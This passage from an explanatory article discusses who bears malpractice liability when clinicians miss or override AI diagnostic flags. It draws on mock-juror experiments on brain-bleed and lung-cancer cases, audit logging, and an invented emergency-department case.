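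A flag for a possible brain bleed is different, because investigating a suspected bleed is already standard care. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag therefore gains little by arguing that the AI recommended something unusual. She can still argue that the bleed was so faint that a competent colleague could have missed it.

### The radiologist who missed what the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might respond to such a case in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults living in the United States, according to Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the others read about one who missed lung cancer. The patient with lung cancer died after a delay in treatment, according to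 Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

Within each case, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. Everyone then answered whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

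| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had correctly flagged what she missed. When the AI made the same mistake she did, their judgments differed only slightly from those in the version without AI, and the differences could be due to chance. So unless jurors heard the error rates, using AI could hurt her defence but did not reliably help it.

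The error rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case. The changes in the cancer case were smaller and, with only about 136 people in each group, could easily be due to chance. Bernstein believes that people assume AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to a radiologist once they know the AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI look very reliable. Jurors who heard the 1% figure may have decided that if such a good system missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

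### Whether the harsher judgement is fair

Jurors have a sensible reason to expect more of a radiologist after the AI flags a bleed. Suppose she misses 10% of bleeds, whether or not the AI flags them, and never reports a bleed that isn't there. These assumptions are invented, but the AI's two error rates are those from the experiment.

Of 100 scans the AI flags, 50 have a bleed. The doctor misses 5 of these and correctly clears the 50 scans without a bleed, so 5 of the 55 flagged scans she clears (9%) have one. Of 1,000 scans the AI doesn't flag, 10 have a bleed, and she misses one. She clears 991 of these scans, of which about 0.1% have a bleed. A scan she clears against the AI's advice is about 90 times as likely to have a bleed as one that she and the AI both call clear, which is a good reason to look again or ask a colleague.

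Given the same sums, it is rather odd that jurors apparently took the 50% figure as an excuse for missing the bleed, because a flag that is right half the time is a serious warning about a brain scan. The figure would excuse the doctor better if she could show that she had taken the flag seriously and still found nothing.

Bernstein's team tested a similar case in 2026. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes an experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. About 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. The second review did not help the patient, but it may have persuaded jurors that the radiologist had been careful. AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether a second review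 would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

The answer-first design for trainees would also produce a record of two looks. A hospital should still check that the second look finds more bleeds, because a record of a cursory second look could impress a jury even if it didn't help patients.

### Following or rejecting treatment advice

An earlier experiment found that doctors may also face blame for following the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In every scenario, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor's liability.

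When the AI advised standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less liability than those who rejected it. When it advised unusual care, Tobia and colleagues found that rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect the doctor in the same way. In the interview *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, Stremitzer said that jurors were almost equally likely to hold the doctor liable for following such advice as for rejecting it, and perhaps slightly less likely if the doctor had followed it.

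This conflicts with the legal analysis, under which a doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability. Price and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but note that a jury's view is only part of a lawsuit. Expert witnesses explain the standard of care, and most cases never reach a jury because a judge decides them or the parties settle.

Herrmann, a doctor, concluded from the results that he should follow AI advice. Stremitzer largely agreed, but added that a doctor with strong reasons to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because a doctor who prevents the harm also avoids liability.

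How strong those reasons must be depends on how differently jurors treat the two mistakes. Suppose exactly one of two treatments will injure the patient, and that after an injury a doctor has a 40% chance of liability if she followed the AI and a 60% chance if she overrode it. If *w* is the chance that the AI is wrong, her risk of liability is 0.4*w* if she follows it and 0.6(1 − *w*) if she overrides it. Overriding is legally safer only when *w* is above 60%. A doctor who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong would therefore lower her legal risk by following it, although overriding it would be better for the patient. If jurors treated both mistakes equally, the threshold would be 50% and this conflict would disappear.

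### What mock jurors cannot show

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, including experts for both sides, look at the scan and argue with each other. Bernstein and colleagues also asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, so participants who answered "no" were not judging whether the mistake caused the injury.

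Deliberation could make the effect of a flag larger or smaller. Suppose that 12 jurors hold the same views as participants in the brain bleed experiment, and that the initial majority usually wins. The chance that at least seven jurors start on the patient's side is about 56% without AI and about 92% when the AI found the bleed. A 17-point difference between individuals therefore becomes a 36-point difference between juries. But the effect could shrink if one juror asks how often the AI raises false alarms, which might change several minds.

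The results may not apply outside the United States either. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to legal systems in which court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability.

All these experiments were about doctors. Jurors might be more lenient towards a nurse who needed permission to override an alert, or a trainee working alone at night. They might also expect a trainee to have deferred to the AI. None of the experiments tested either possibility.

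### What an audit log adds to a dispute

Lawsuits often begin long after the events, when staff no longer remember one alert among thousands. An audit log can show when a flag appeared, who opened it, what permissions they had and what reason they gave for their decision. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. If a hospital keeps no record of a correct flag, a jury may never learn that the AI found the bleed.

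Bernstein's figures suggest that such a record could make a radiologist's defence harder. But a hospital that discards flags to protect its staff would lose the evidence it needs to investigate missed alerts and defend people who handled them well. The log may show that a nurse rang the doctor within two minutes, or that a radiologist never received the flag.

The recorded reason also has to be specific. A note such as "Bright area unchanged since last year's scan" gives an expert something to check and is harder to dismiss as an excuse invented for the trial than "Dismissed: other", which gives a court almost no information. Stremitzer thought it would be hugely valuable for doctors to document disagreement with the AI even when they follow its advice, mainly because this could reveal where AI and doctors systematically differ. Tobia said research was still needed on whether an explanation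 changes jurors' judgement.

A doctor's reason for disagreeing with the AI matters even more when the evidence is a conversation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatry study, one doctor raised the case of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient, whom a doctor then interviews. Experts can re-examine a brain scan years later, but they cannot repeat that interview, so the doctor's note may be the only evidence of why she disagreed.

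A hospital should also record the software version, the alert threshold and the tool's error rates among the hospital's own patients at the time. Jurors in the brain bleed experiment responded strongly to error rates, and a company's figures from another hospital may be wrong for these patients. Even a detailed log cannot establish whether a nurse read an alert that she had open for four seconds.

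### One missed flag, three members of staff

In this invented case, a man comes to an emergency department after a fall. At 1:10 a.m. the AI correctly flags a brain bleed on his scan. His nurse, who has view-only access, opens the flag at 1:14. At 1:20 a radiology resident dismisses it as a scanner artefact and reports the scan as clear. The emergency doctor relies on that report and sends the patient home at 2:00. At 7:30 a senior radiologist signs the final report without opening the AI output. The man returns at 10:00 with permanent brain damage.

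The nurse could not dismiss the flag or order another scan, so she is not to blame for the resident's decision. She could have asked whether a doctor had dealt with the flag. If the patient looked well and the scan report was clear, a reasonable nurse might have accepted it. If he was becoming drowsy and she told nobody, she may have breached her duty whatever the AI had found. Price and colleagues explain that most nurses are hospital employees, so the hospital may have to pay for their negligence at work. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

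The resident had the authority to dismiss the flag, at least provisionally, and a wrong decision is not automatically negligent. Experts would ask whether a competent reader could have mistaken the bleed for an artefact. Her position is worse if hospital policy required her to ring a senior before dismissing a flag. But if the software let her dismiss it with one click and nobody had explained the policy, the hospital shares responsibility.

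The senior radiologist could have reversed the dismissal and called the patient back. If a competent colleague would have looked at the AI output or seen the bleed unaided, he breached his duty too. His liability then depends on the timing. If surgery could have prevented the damage only before 5:00, his mistake at 7:30 did not cause it, but if surgery would have worked until 9:00, his mistake and the resident's may both have contributed. The time stamps help experts distinguish these cases, but medical evidence has to establish when treatment would have been too late.

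The hospital let a trainee's dismissal of the AI's output stand for six hours without review. Price and colleagues doubt that courts will require hospitals to supervise each AI recommendation as staff act on it. They consider a claim somewhat more plausible if it alleges that the hospital chose the AI system carelessly or kept using it without proper checks.

### Whether clinicians absorb the blame for AI

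The resident and the senior radiologist did not choose the software or the number of scans they had to read, but their names are on the reports. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, warn that clinicians in this position may become "liability sinks". As the final checkpoint, they may draw liability away from the people who designed the AI or decided how to use it.

In the project, British clinicians held mock diabetes and obstetrics consultations with actors playing patients. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, not of how courts would decide. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, also has ties to an organisation that defends doctors against claims.

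*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate sepsis tool, asks its doctors only to check the outputs and gives them so many patients that they accept whatever the AI recommends. If a patient is harmed, the doctor who approved the output may be blamed for a workflow that the clinic designed.

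Price and colleagues report that most American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to developers of healthcare software, apparently because the software only makes recommendations and a doctor decides. A doctor's signature can therefore help protect the developer, even if the doctor had little chance of finding the software's error.

The main reply is that the person who signs had the last chance to prevent the harm. A patient cannot check the software and relies on a professional who can. If doctors could always blame the AI, they would have less reason to read what they sign. Medical Economics (2025) reports that 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups generally agreed that ultimate responsibility was theirs, although some wanted to share it if they had followed the AI's instructions properly.

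This reply is convincing when the signer had the time, information and authority to find the mistake. The senior radiologist could open the scan and compare it with the flag. A g-AMIE overseer could not make a similar check on questions the software never asked. Earlier mistakes are also not excused just because the signer had the last chance to catch them. Several people can be liable for one injury, unless a court treats a later mistake as a superseding cause.

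Doctors may face less liability overall even if they bear a larger share of it, provided that AI prevents enough injuries. Price and colleagues make this point about hospitals, but it also applies to doctors. Suppose that doctors, hospitals and developers share liability for 150 injuries equally, so doctors answer for the equivalent of 50. If AI doubles the doctors' share to two-thirds but cuts injuries by 60%, they answer for 40 of the remaining 60. If it cuts injuries by only 40%, they answer for 60 of the remaining 90. When their share doubles, doctors benefit only if injuries fall by more than half.

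Companies and hospitals can also agree in advance to divide the costs differently. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries arising from its system. A hospital buying software that needs a clinician's signature could ask for similar terms, so that the clinician does not pay for a fault she could not have found.
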